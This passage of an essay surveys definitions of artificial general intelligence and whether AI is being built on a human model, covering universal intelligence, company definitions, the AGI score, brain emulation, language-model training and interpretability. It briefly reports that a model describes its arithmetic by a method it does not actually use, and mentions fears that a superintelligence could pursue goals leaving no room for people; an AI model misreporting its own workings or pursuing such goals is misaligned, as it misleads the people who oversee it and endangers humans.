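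Environments need some weighting because there are infinitely many of them, and they can't all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. A complicated polynomial also fits them and gives 58 as the next number, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test. Under this weighting, agents that on average favor the simpler pattern score higher.

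For example, suppose there are only two environments. The first is a game that rewards the player for alternating between two buttons, and its shortest program is 2 bits long. The second is chess, whose shortest program is 5 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) A chess specialist does very badly at the button game, while a generalist does well at it but plays chess poorly.

| | Weight | Specialist | Generalist |
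|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, button game (K = 2) | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected reward, chess (K = 5) | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Plain average | | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Universal intelligence | | 0.056 | 0.231 |

The specialist gets 1/4 × 0.1 plus 1/32 × 1.0, or about 0.056. The generalist gets 1/4 × 0.9 plus 1/32 × 0.2, or about 0.231. Their unweighted averages are equal, but the generalist has about four times the universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because that program can pick up simple patterns almost anywhere.

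The formula doesn't refer to people in any of the five senses. Legg and Hutter place no limits on the agent's internal workings, and its goal is whatever the environment rewards. When critics raise Block's machine, which looks up all its answers in a giant table, Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how an agent works, provided that it performs well over a huge range of problems. They also suspect that people might not score especially well, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses, which may be little help in an arbitrary environment.

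Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric". This is slightly too strong, because K depends on a *reference machine*, the idealised computer whose programs are measured. Changing the reference machine can change which tasks count as simple. If chess takes 2 bits on another machine and the button game takes 5, the specialist scores about 0.253 and the generalist about 0.078, which reverses their order. A reference machine with built-in instructions for faces and speech would favour agents that are good at what people are good at. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of machine can change how agents rank. They expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant way to remove the dependence.

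Another objection concerns Occam's razor itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects simplicity as the basis for weighting those environments. If that is right, the formula needs other weights, though they still wouldn't have to refer to people.

The more practical problem is that nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore offer a definition rather than a test. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a usable test from it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and described the task as "not straightforward". Researchers who want to know how far AI has come need something they can measure today, so most of them compare AI with people.

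### Human-level as a practical target

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, leaves people out of his definition of general intelligence but still uses them as the target. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes his definition as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources". This definition doesn't tie AGI to human characteristics, so an intelligent octopus or a very strange machine could qualify.

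Yet Goertzel's survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), describes a community trying to build systems with general intelligence comparable to that of people, and perhaps eventually greater. He also co-wrote *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a roadmap that adopts what it calls a pragmatic goal, draws partly on developmental psychology, and proposes seven scenarios as milestones. A human-level target is attractive because researchers with rival theories of intelligence can at least agree on what a person can do, and can design tasks to match.

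Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and John McCarthy all defined intelligence without requiring likeness to humans, though Kelly's readers might expect otherwise. Among the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected, Minsky's is the ability to solve hard problems, and Kurzweil's is the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. McCarthy, the first-named proposer of the Dartmouth study, called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and thought that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. Kurzweil was the only believer Kelly quoted at length, and the quotation compared machines with the neocortex. He apparently used the brain to judge AI's progress without making likeness to it part of his definition of intelligence.

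François Chollet, who designs tests of AI, follows the same pattern. Fletcher and Khan explain that he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because a developer can get high scores on known tasks by using enough data. That definition could apply to any kind of learner. But *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) quotes his practical criterion for AGI, which is that nobody can any longer devise tests that are easy for humans and impossible for AI.

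### Definitions with a human yardstick

The companies that build the most capable systems define general AI by comparing it with humans. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fletcher and Khan cite this alongside Google DeepMind's "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" and Microsoft's remark that people often see AGI as the point where AI can match human performance at all tasks.

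All three definitions concern the level and breadth of a system's abilities, but they require different amounts of each. A system could meet OpenAI's standard and still be useless at comforting a frightened child, if that is a small enough part of paid work. Microsoft's wording allows no such exceptions. None of the companies requires the machine to work as a person does or to want what people want.

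OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also agreed to a definition of AGI that makes no comparison with humans. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This works as a contractual trigger but is a poor definition of intelligence, since a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions.

Google DeepMind has described in the most detail how AI should be compared with people. Its 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework rates systems on performance, measured in percentiles of human ability, and on generality, the range of tasks a system covers. It treats AGI as a series of stages rather than a single endpoint.

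The company's newer framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. An evaluator would give the AI a range of unpublished tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the AI beats in each faculty. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in each faculty, while one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost everyone.

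Burnell and colleagues took the faculties in their framework from research on human minds, but they do not expect AI to have a humanlike mind. The framework measures what a system can do and makes no assumptions about how it does it. They think that some aspects of human cognition probably will not matter for artificial systems, and that researchers will probably find cognitive processes in machines that humans do not have. They also treat a system's motives as a separate matter to measure, including how willing it is to take risks and how well its values fit human values.

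Legg co-wrote the framework, so he helped write both the formula that makes no reference to humans and a test centred on a human sample. The two are consistent if the test includes the human sample because evaluators need a reference point they can test.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a demanding version of the same standard by defining AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. A machine that plans poorly would not qualify, however well it translates. The definition therefore treats human ability in each area as a minimum. A system that equals people in every area and is a thousand times better in three of them would qualify, even though its profile of abilities would be very different from a human's.

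### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) ties the concept more closely to human psychology than the other definitions here. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and level of its abilities. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current methods, and Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who both appeared among Kelly's believers or gurus.

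To make the definition measurable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and many narrow ones, such as mentally rotating a shape. The researchers adapted ten broad abilities for machines and weighted them equally. A system that can do every task scores 100%, which counts as AGI.

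| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

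The two systems are OpenAI language models, and their scores vary widely across abilities. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, such as what a user had told it the day before. Both models scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

These October 2025 results probably understate what newer models can do. Updated scores are hard to find. In August 2026 the project's web page, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the paper *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 figures.

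The choice of domains affects what counts as generally intelligent. A system that neither takes in nor produces sound but is superhuman at everything else would lose all 10 points for auditory processing and 2 for auditory working memory, so it could score at most 88%. A few of the other tests also involve sound. The system could not count as an AGI under this definition, even if it ran a research laboratory better than any person could. A deaf scientist would lose many of the same points, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

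Superhuman ability elsewhere can't make up the loss, because the score stops at the level of a proficient adult. GPT-5 already had the maximum for mathematics, so a system that could prove theorems far beyond any mathematician would score no higher. Other gaps don't lower the score. As *A minimal dynamical model* explains, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of the sixteen broad abilities on the psychologists' list, including smell and touch. A machine therefore needs hearing, but not a sense of smell, to count as an AGI.

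Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They call their weights one of many possible configurations, warn that the total score can mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and so would have a kind of amnesia. It would outscore the deaf system, although amnesia would be a greater handicap in most work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the problem arises when the theory is turned into a test. The theory of human abilities is well established, but it doesn't specify how to weight the domains, treat a missing sense or add up the results for a machine.

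Legg and Hutter had raised a deeper objection to this kind of test in 2007. Psychologists can infer a person's general ability from a few dozen puzzles because they know that the person isn't a bundle of programs written to solve those puzzles. A computer might be such a bundle, and be nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and by advising evaluators to reword questions that a developer may have trained a system on. This makes cheating harder, but it can't fully justify inferring a machine's general ability from its test results, because nobody knows whether abilities that go together in people also go together in machines.

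This definition comes closer than the others to assuming that general AI will work like a human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence", and they want to know whether an AI has the separate abilities that people have, not just whether it can get by without them. They object to workarounds they call "capability contortions", such as rereading an enormous amount of text each time to make up for a lack of long-term memory, or searching the web to make up for unreliable recall.

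But they object to rereading because it takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that last for weeks. They suggest an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings as it gains experience, and they do not claim that brains work that way. They want AI to do what human memory does, and they leave the mechanism to engineers.

The table below sorts the main definitions by the respects in which they use humans as a standard.

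| Definition | Workings | Ability profile | Level | Breadth | Motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal | One possible route | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nilsson's job test | No | Partly, through the choice of jobs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legg and Hutter | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's charter | No | No | Yes, to be exceeded | Most paid work | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | No | As a minimum | Yes | Yes | No |
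| Hendrycks and colleagues | Slightly, in discounting workarounds | As a minimum | Yes | Yes | No |

The definitions agree most in the last column, where none of them includes human motives. Researchers could still expect general AI to have such motives without making them part of the definition.

### Is "human-level" well defined?

Human ability is of little use as a standard for general AI unless it is clear which humans are meant. Fletcher and Khan point out that "as capable as humans" could refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average of everyone. These standards are far apart. Most adults can't play the violin, so a machine that plays a tune badly is better than the average person but much worse than a soloist.

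Majumdar (2026) concludes in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a theoretical definition. His reasons are that people differ by culture, education and access to tools, and that there is no agreed list of tasks or limit on resources for comparing them with a machine. He adds that people aren't general problem-solvers, a view that Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues share.

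Majumdar proposes making every claim of generality relative to a stated mix of tasks. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of written tasks and 20% of spoken ones. If one task in ten is spoken, it succeeds 87.5% of the time. If half are spoken, the same system succeeds only 57.5% of the time. Majumdar proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI, so "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the mix, the measure of success and the resources allowed.

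Burnell and colleagues answer part of this objection by specifying which people they mean and reporting a position within the human range instead of a pass or fail. Hendrycks and colleagues also name a type of person and list the tasks. Anyone who disagrees with these choices can make different ones and check whether the conclusion changes.

The other part of the objection still holds, because somebody has to choose the tasks. But it applies just as much to definitions that don't mention people. Legg and Hutter's weights also amount to a mix of tasks, one that favours environments with short programs. So leaving people out doesn't make a definition neutral, and a vague human standard may be no worse than a precise one that few people care about. I think the objection weakens claims that AGI has or hasn't arrived much more than it weakens the use of "human-level" as a rough direction for research.

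### Should AGI be the goal?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would also drop AGI as a direction for research. They argue that pursuing AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and they identify six "traps" that it worsens.

The first trap is an illusion of consensus. People seem to agree on a goal because they use the same term, but one may mean a profitable product and another a mind as versatile as ours. The second is bad science, because a claim about something so vague is hard to refute. A third is presenting a choice of values as a technical matter. The paper gives universal intelligence as an example, which is somewhat fair, since Legg and Hutter say their measure depends on no subjective criteria even though they had to choose the weights.

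The remaining traps concern how the field picks its goals. Money or luck may determine them, as when OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic value. Researchers may use "generality" to put off deciding what a system is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of that word in machine learning, from handling many tasks to accepting many kinds of data. Finally, the pursuit of AGI can exclude other disciplines and the communities the technology will affect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific and more varied goals, set by a wider range of people.

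Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider whether the field could keep AGI as its goal and define it better. They credit DeepMind's *Levels* framework with bringing disagreements into the open, but they reject this approach for three reasons. First, people usually want AGI as a goal because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. Second, the words "intelligence" and "general" will keep attracting hype however carefully researchers define them. Third, if the field needs a single aim, it should be to benefit people.

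The second reason seems the weakest to me, because a detailed profile like GPT-5's, with its zero for storing memories, gives the public a good way to resist hype. The first reason is stronger, but it is an argument against making AGI the only goal. A field can have one group working on AGI while others work on better weather forecasts.

In their paper, sixteen critics of AGI agree with Kelly that many researchers pursue human-level intelligence as a goal, so he didn't invent that part of his claim. But they also write that AI research "is no longer concerned with modeling human cognition", and complain that developers define intelligence to suit their tests and products. By their account, researchers pay too little attention to the human mind to be copying it.

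## Whether general AI is being built on a human model

Most definitions of AGI leave open how engineers should reach it. Some researchers try to copy people, but they copy very different things, from the wiring of the brain to the way children learn. The companies with the most capable systems instead train large networks on human writing, and their systems come to resemble people because of that training.

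### Copying the brain

Whole brain emulation is the most literal attempt to build general AI on a human model. Engineers would scan a particular brain and run a detailed software copy of it. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) write that a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

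*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

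To emulate a brain, engineers would need a complete record of its parts and connections, and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom think it entirely possible to gather all of this without learning how the brain produces intelligence.

The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much detail it has to include. The table gives some of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for running a human brain at normal speed, with the earliest year in which they expected $1 million to buy enough computing power.

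| Level of detail | Operations per second | Year, on the supercomputer trend | Year, on the ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that send each other signals | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Proteins in each part of a neuron | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Movements of single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

They concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if electrical activity is enough. Nobody yet knows whether it is, and Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central question because hormones, proteins and cells other than neurons may also matter.

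A shortage of data holds the field back more than a shortage of computers. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. One team has run a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a person has, on some 14,000 graphics processors, but it had to estimate the connections from brain scans because no map of them exists. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such runs as feasibility tests.

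Work on the fruit fly is much further along. In 2024 researchers completed a map of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model from the map, giving every neuron the same electrical properties and setting the strength of each link by the number of contacts between the two cells. When they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through the model to the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. Experiments on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions and contradicted others, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. The map supplied only the layout and the number of contacts, so the modellers had to predict or assume the rest.

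In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a virtual body that walks, cleans itself and feeds, and announced that it had uploaded a fly. Hobbyists later connected fly brain maps to video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) replied that "we have not uploaded flies". Mineault found that most of the hobbyists' demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run all the way from sensation to movement. For example, the fly that plays the music game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

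The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, and eventually a human one. The two-year target for the mouse looks optimistic. Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that recent advances could allow researchers to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, and an emulation needs more than a map. He expects the first human emulation in the next few decades. The Allen Institute, which had a scientist on the same report, gives a similar estimate.

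A Stanford University project sounds similar but would copy much less. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Because such imaging cannot pick out individual neurons, the result would be what Sandberg and Bostrom call a simulation. At best, it could predict a brain's activity without reproducing its circuits.

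Brain emulation is the clearest attempt to build a mind on the human model, but very few people work on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide do so directly, and probably no more than 5,000 if they include neighbouring fields. A single large AI conference attracts more people than that. Some emulation researchers hope to make AI more like us. Schons at first wanted to give AI models human patterns of thought so that they would act more in line with human values, but he has become less sure this would work, given how fast AI is developing.

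Sandberg and Bostrom, one of the believers Kelly names, wrote the best-known plan for copying a human brain, but they treated AI as a separate technology. They thought brain emulation had a well-defined goal, while nobody had a clear way to measure how far away AI was.

### Copying the mind

Other researchers try to copy the way people think and leave the biology aside. A cognitive architecture is a program that embodies a theory of the mind's fixed machinery, such as its kinds of memory and the way it chooses what to do next. Allen Newell, who had built the General Problem Solver with Herbert Simon, later developed an architecture called Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s. Soar stores much of its knowledge as if-then rules. On each cycle, the program uses these rules to identify possible actions, then picks one and carries it out. If the rules don't settle which action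 to take, the program treats that choice as a new problem, solves it and stores the solution as another rule.

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, also predicts how long people take and what mistakes they make. For instance, it gives every remembered fact an activation, A, that depends on how often and how recently a person has used the fact:

A = ln(Σ t^(−d)), summed over every past use of the fact

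Here t is the number of seconds since each use, and d is the rate of forgetting, which researchers usually set at 0.5. Suppose someone used a phone number 1, 4 and 16 seconds ago. The three terms are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75. If the only use had been 16 seconds ago, the sum would be 0.25. In the simplest version of the model, recall time is inversely proportional to this sum, so the person would take seven times as long to remember the number. Psychologists can test predictions like this one in the laboratory.

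Researchers who build cognitive architectures try to make programs that work like the human mind and often that make human-like errors. Kelly's third assumption would have described these researchers fairly if he had been writing about them. But many of them use the programs mainly to explain how people think, and the leading AI companies don't build their main systems this way.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues urged engineers to draw more on human intelligence. They compared human players with a DeepMind network that had learned to play Atari video games. The network had about 924 hours of practice at each game, and the person it was compared with had two hours. In the game Frostbite, the network still scored less than a tenth as much as the person. Lake and colleagues concluded that machines should start with a basic grasp of objects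 and of people's aims, as infants seem to, and should learn by building models of cause and effect.

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, but only after far more practice than any person gets, so it still learned more slowly than people do. Lake and colleagues had also presented their proposal as a departure from the engineering trends of the time, which suggests that most researchers did not already assume that AI should learn as people do.

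Demis Hassabis and three colleagues made a milder case in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). One of their examples is the same Atari network, which stored its past experiences and trained on them again later. They compare this to how the hippocampus, a part of the brain, replays recent events during rest. But they treat likeness to biology as a guide and not a requirement, because engineers ultimately care about what works. Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience and sat on the panel of "gurus" that Kelly cited, so he would be one of the panel members most likely to assume that AI must be built like a brain.

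In their 2023 NeuroAI paper, Anthony Zador and colleagues objected to the comparison between AI and aircraft. They also proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to handle the physical world as well as its living counterpart does. Like Lake and colleagues, they were calling for the field to change course.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards by trial and error, thinks the history of AI counts against modeling machines on humans. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods that use more computing power have always proved most effective in the end, by a large margin. The two methods he means are search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

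Chess is one of his main examples. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Some objected that this was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, when programs that combined search with practice against themselves overtook programs built on human knowledge.

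The same thing happened outside games. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, some entrants programmed in what they knew about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that used less knowledge of speech and much more calculation. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, but later replaced them with networks that learn from examples.

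Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if the computing power available to them were fixed, though computing keeps getting cheaper. Adding human knowledge to a program is satisfying and improves it quickly, but the gains level off and the complexity later gets in the way. He concludes that programs modelled on "how we think we think" eventually lose.

*The Bitter Lesson* has evidence for both sides of the dispute over Kelly. In this 2019 essay, Sutton, a leading AI researcher, wrote that many of his colleagues had kept building systems to work the way they "thought their own minds worked", and complained that the field had still not fully learned better. But these were mostly programs for single tasks such as chess, and Sutton said their approach had lost. Anyone who followed his advice would expect general AI to come from methods that owe little to human introspection.

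The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He accepted that Sutton had many good examples, and noted that Sutton's view suited many newcomers to AI, who preferred large learning networks to specially designed structures. But he argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Image-recognition networks, for example, work well partly because people designed them to treat a cat on the left of a picture like a cat on the right. Sutton had allowed for this, writing that modern vision systems still build in a few such ideas. The idea of treating both positions alike came partly from studies of cats' visual systems, so even a field that has learned Sutton's lesson may keep some structure from biology.

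Sutton also kept one human standard, since he wanted machines that "can discover like we can", without building in what people have already discovered. He took people as the model for the ability to discover, but left open how machines would do it.

### How language models come to resemble people

Language models fit Sutton's advice fairly well, since they get most of their ability from learning on a huge scale. Yet they often sound human because engineers train them on human writing.

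Engineers start by splitting a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. In "the cat sat on the mat", the penalty for "mat" is about 1.39 if the model gave it a probability of 0.25, and about 0.69 if the probability was 0.5. After each batch of text, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty.

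Most language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. Its main operation, "attention", takes its name from psychology, but it is a weighted average of information from different positions in a text. The transformer was appealing largely because many processors could train it in parallel.

Language models are also trained on far more language than a person encounters. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A child may hear about 100 million words by the age of 13, so the models were trained on more than 100,000 times as much language.

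A model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To make it more useful, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second model to give each answer a score, r, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. In some versions, another AI model makes some of the comparisons, following written principles.

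Developers also train models on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming problems. The model tries each problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This can pull a model away from human habits, because it rewards a strange method as much as a familiar one if both give the right result.

Many developers give the model a character. They specify that an assistant should be, for example, curious, patient and honest, and train the model on conversations that fit this description. This can make the model seem much more like a person, but whether it then has anything like human motives is a separate dispute.

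A language model therefore gets its human likeness from the text, the preferences and the character, without its developers having to copy a brain. In that respect it resembles the model trained on a diary, but its text comes from millions of people.

But knowing how a model was trained isn't enough to know how it works. A program trained to predict what people write might learn some of the procedures people use, because those procedures predict well. Researchers have to examine the models to find out.

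### Human choices and machine arithmetic

Centaur, a language model trained on choices from psychology experiments, is the strongest recent evidence that developers can make such a model behave like a person. Binz, Akata and colleagues first described it in *Centaur* (2024), and *Nature* published the work in 2025. They left the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters on the choices of more than 60,000 people. Centaur then predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the original Llama did.

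The team also compared the model's internal activity with brain scans and found that Centaur's activity predicted people's brain activity better after the extra training. This is weak evidence of likeness beyond behaviour, because two systems can carry related information, such as which option looks better, and still use it in different ways.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that predicting human choices does not show that a model shares human mechanisms, and that researchers need to examine the training data carefully before interpreting the scores of a model like Centaur. A model trained on thousands of people's choices in a gambling game can learn that players tend to return to an option that has just paid out. It can then predict the next player's choices without weighing risks and rewards as the player does. Centaur's success in unfamiliar experiments shows that it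 has learned more than a list of past answers, but it may have learned only general facts about how people behave.

Centaur also provides little evidence about whether AI developers assume a human model. Binz and colleagues had to collect a special dataset and train Llama further to get predictions this good. If ordinary training already produced a close copy of human choice, the extra training would have improved the predictions much less.

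In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked more directly at how a language model works. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They replaced parts of the network with components they could interpret, traced which components affected the answer, and tested their account by suppressing or changing some of those components.

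One of their examples is 36 + 59. The model computes the sum along two paths at once. One path estimates the answer at roughly 92, while the other uses the 6 and the 9 to calculate the last digit exactly, which is 5. Together they give 95. But when someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

The explanation probably comes from human text, which often describes how to carry the 1. The method itself developed during training, without anyone teaching it. So anyone who judged the model's arithmetic by its explanation would think it more humanlike than it is.

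Still, the gap is smaller than it first looks. People also estimate sums, and many know without calculating that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Psychologists have also found that people often give plausible but wrong explanations of their own behaviour. But the model uses two parallel paths for a sum that most adults would do by carrying, and that does look unhuman. This is one small calculation in one older model, but it fits the finding in *Process Matters* that people and AI agents can get similar scores while doing a task in measurably different ways.

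### Does human-like thought need human-like tissue?

Kelly expects such differences because he thinks only brain-like tissue could do human-like thinking in real time. On The Technium he adds that people think with their whole bodies, including the gut's nervous system, so a machine with a very different body would think differently. He predicts that brains grown from human-like neurons would think more like us, but would be so expensive that it would be cheaper to make a human.

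Evidence about hardware has increasingly weakened Kelly's argument about speed. The model with 86 billion neurons ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. However, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern graphics processor already calculates fast enough for a mouse brain made of simplified neurons, although the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and the chip has 0.288. Silicon may stay too slow for a very long time if faithful emulation requires simulating every protein, but Kelly gives no evidence that it does.

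His point about the body is a good reason for engineers to include one, but it doesn't rule out silicon. Sandberg and Bostrom planned for a simulated body and surroundings, and expected them to need only a small fraction of the computing power required to simulate the brain. The comparison with making a baby is weaker, because a newborn needs about two decades of upbringing before it can do skilled work, and even then nobody can copy the person or make them think faster.

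Kelly may still be right that silicon minds will not work the way ours do. His claim was about the process of thought, so language models that pass for people in conversation don't refute it, and the arithmetic example gives it a little support.

In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the blogger Kaura agrees with him that copying a literal human brain, with all its noise and redundancy, would probably be inefficient, and that people might always do human-style reasoning more efficiently than a silicon computer. But an AI "needs to get stuff done", which mostly means predicting the world and acting on it, and Kaura sees no reason why silicon should be bad at that. The same applies to useful AI, since a hospital that wants a program to find tumours doesn't need it to look at scans as a radiologist would.

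### The space of possible minds

Kelly listed more than 20 kinds of mind that people might build. The list starts with a mind like ours but faster, which he called the easiest to imagine, and includes a vast mind made of millions of dumb ones and a mind that never forgets anything. He thought the human kind would be "stuck in the corner somewhere" on a map of all possible intelligences.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had used almost the same image nine years earlier. He co-founded MIRI and became one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence could destroy humanity. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he warned against assuming that an AI would be like a person, and asked readers to picture a map of possible minds on which all humans fit inside a tiny circle in one corner.

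Bostrom agrees, describing human minds in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. He writes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us only because we are used to comparing people with people. *Superintelligence* (2014) also predicts that most AIs will probably be "extremely alien". That book is the source of the graph Kelly used, which ranks minds along one line by how capable they are. Bostrom never claimed that minds at the same height on the graph would work in the same way.

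Kelly largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, two of the most prominent people on the other side, about whether advanced AI will resemble us. But Kelly thinks alien minds will be valuable because they complement ours, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom worry that a mind unlike ours could be very capable and pursue a goal that leaves no room for people.

The size of the space of possible minds doesn't show which kind engineers will build. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote those works before anyone had built a capable AI by training it on most of what people have put online. In behaviour, at least, such systems are more like humans than a mind picked at random from that space would be. Training on tasks with checkable answers may make later systems less human-like, since it puts less pressure on them to do things as people do.

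## What surveys of researchers show

Sutton, Yudkowsky and Bostrom are well known, but their views may not be typical of the field. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) counted more than 165,000 people named as authors on AI papers in one online archive between January 2020 and February 2024.

Surveys have asked AI researchers what they mean by intelligence, what they are trying to build and which methods they expect to work. Their answers are only indirect evidence about Kelly's claim, because no large survey appears to have asked whether advanced AI will think as people do.

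### What researchers call intelligent

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which criteria matter to their own use of the word "intelligence". Their survey, reported in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, ran between November 2024 and January 2025. It received 303 complete responses, mostly from academics, in fields that included language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and linguistics.

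| Criterion | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Generalization (handling new types of data and situations) | 86% |
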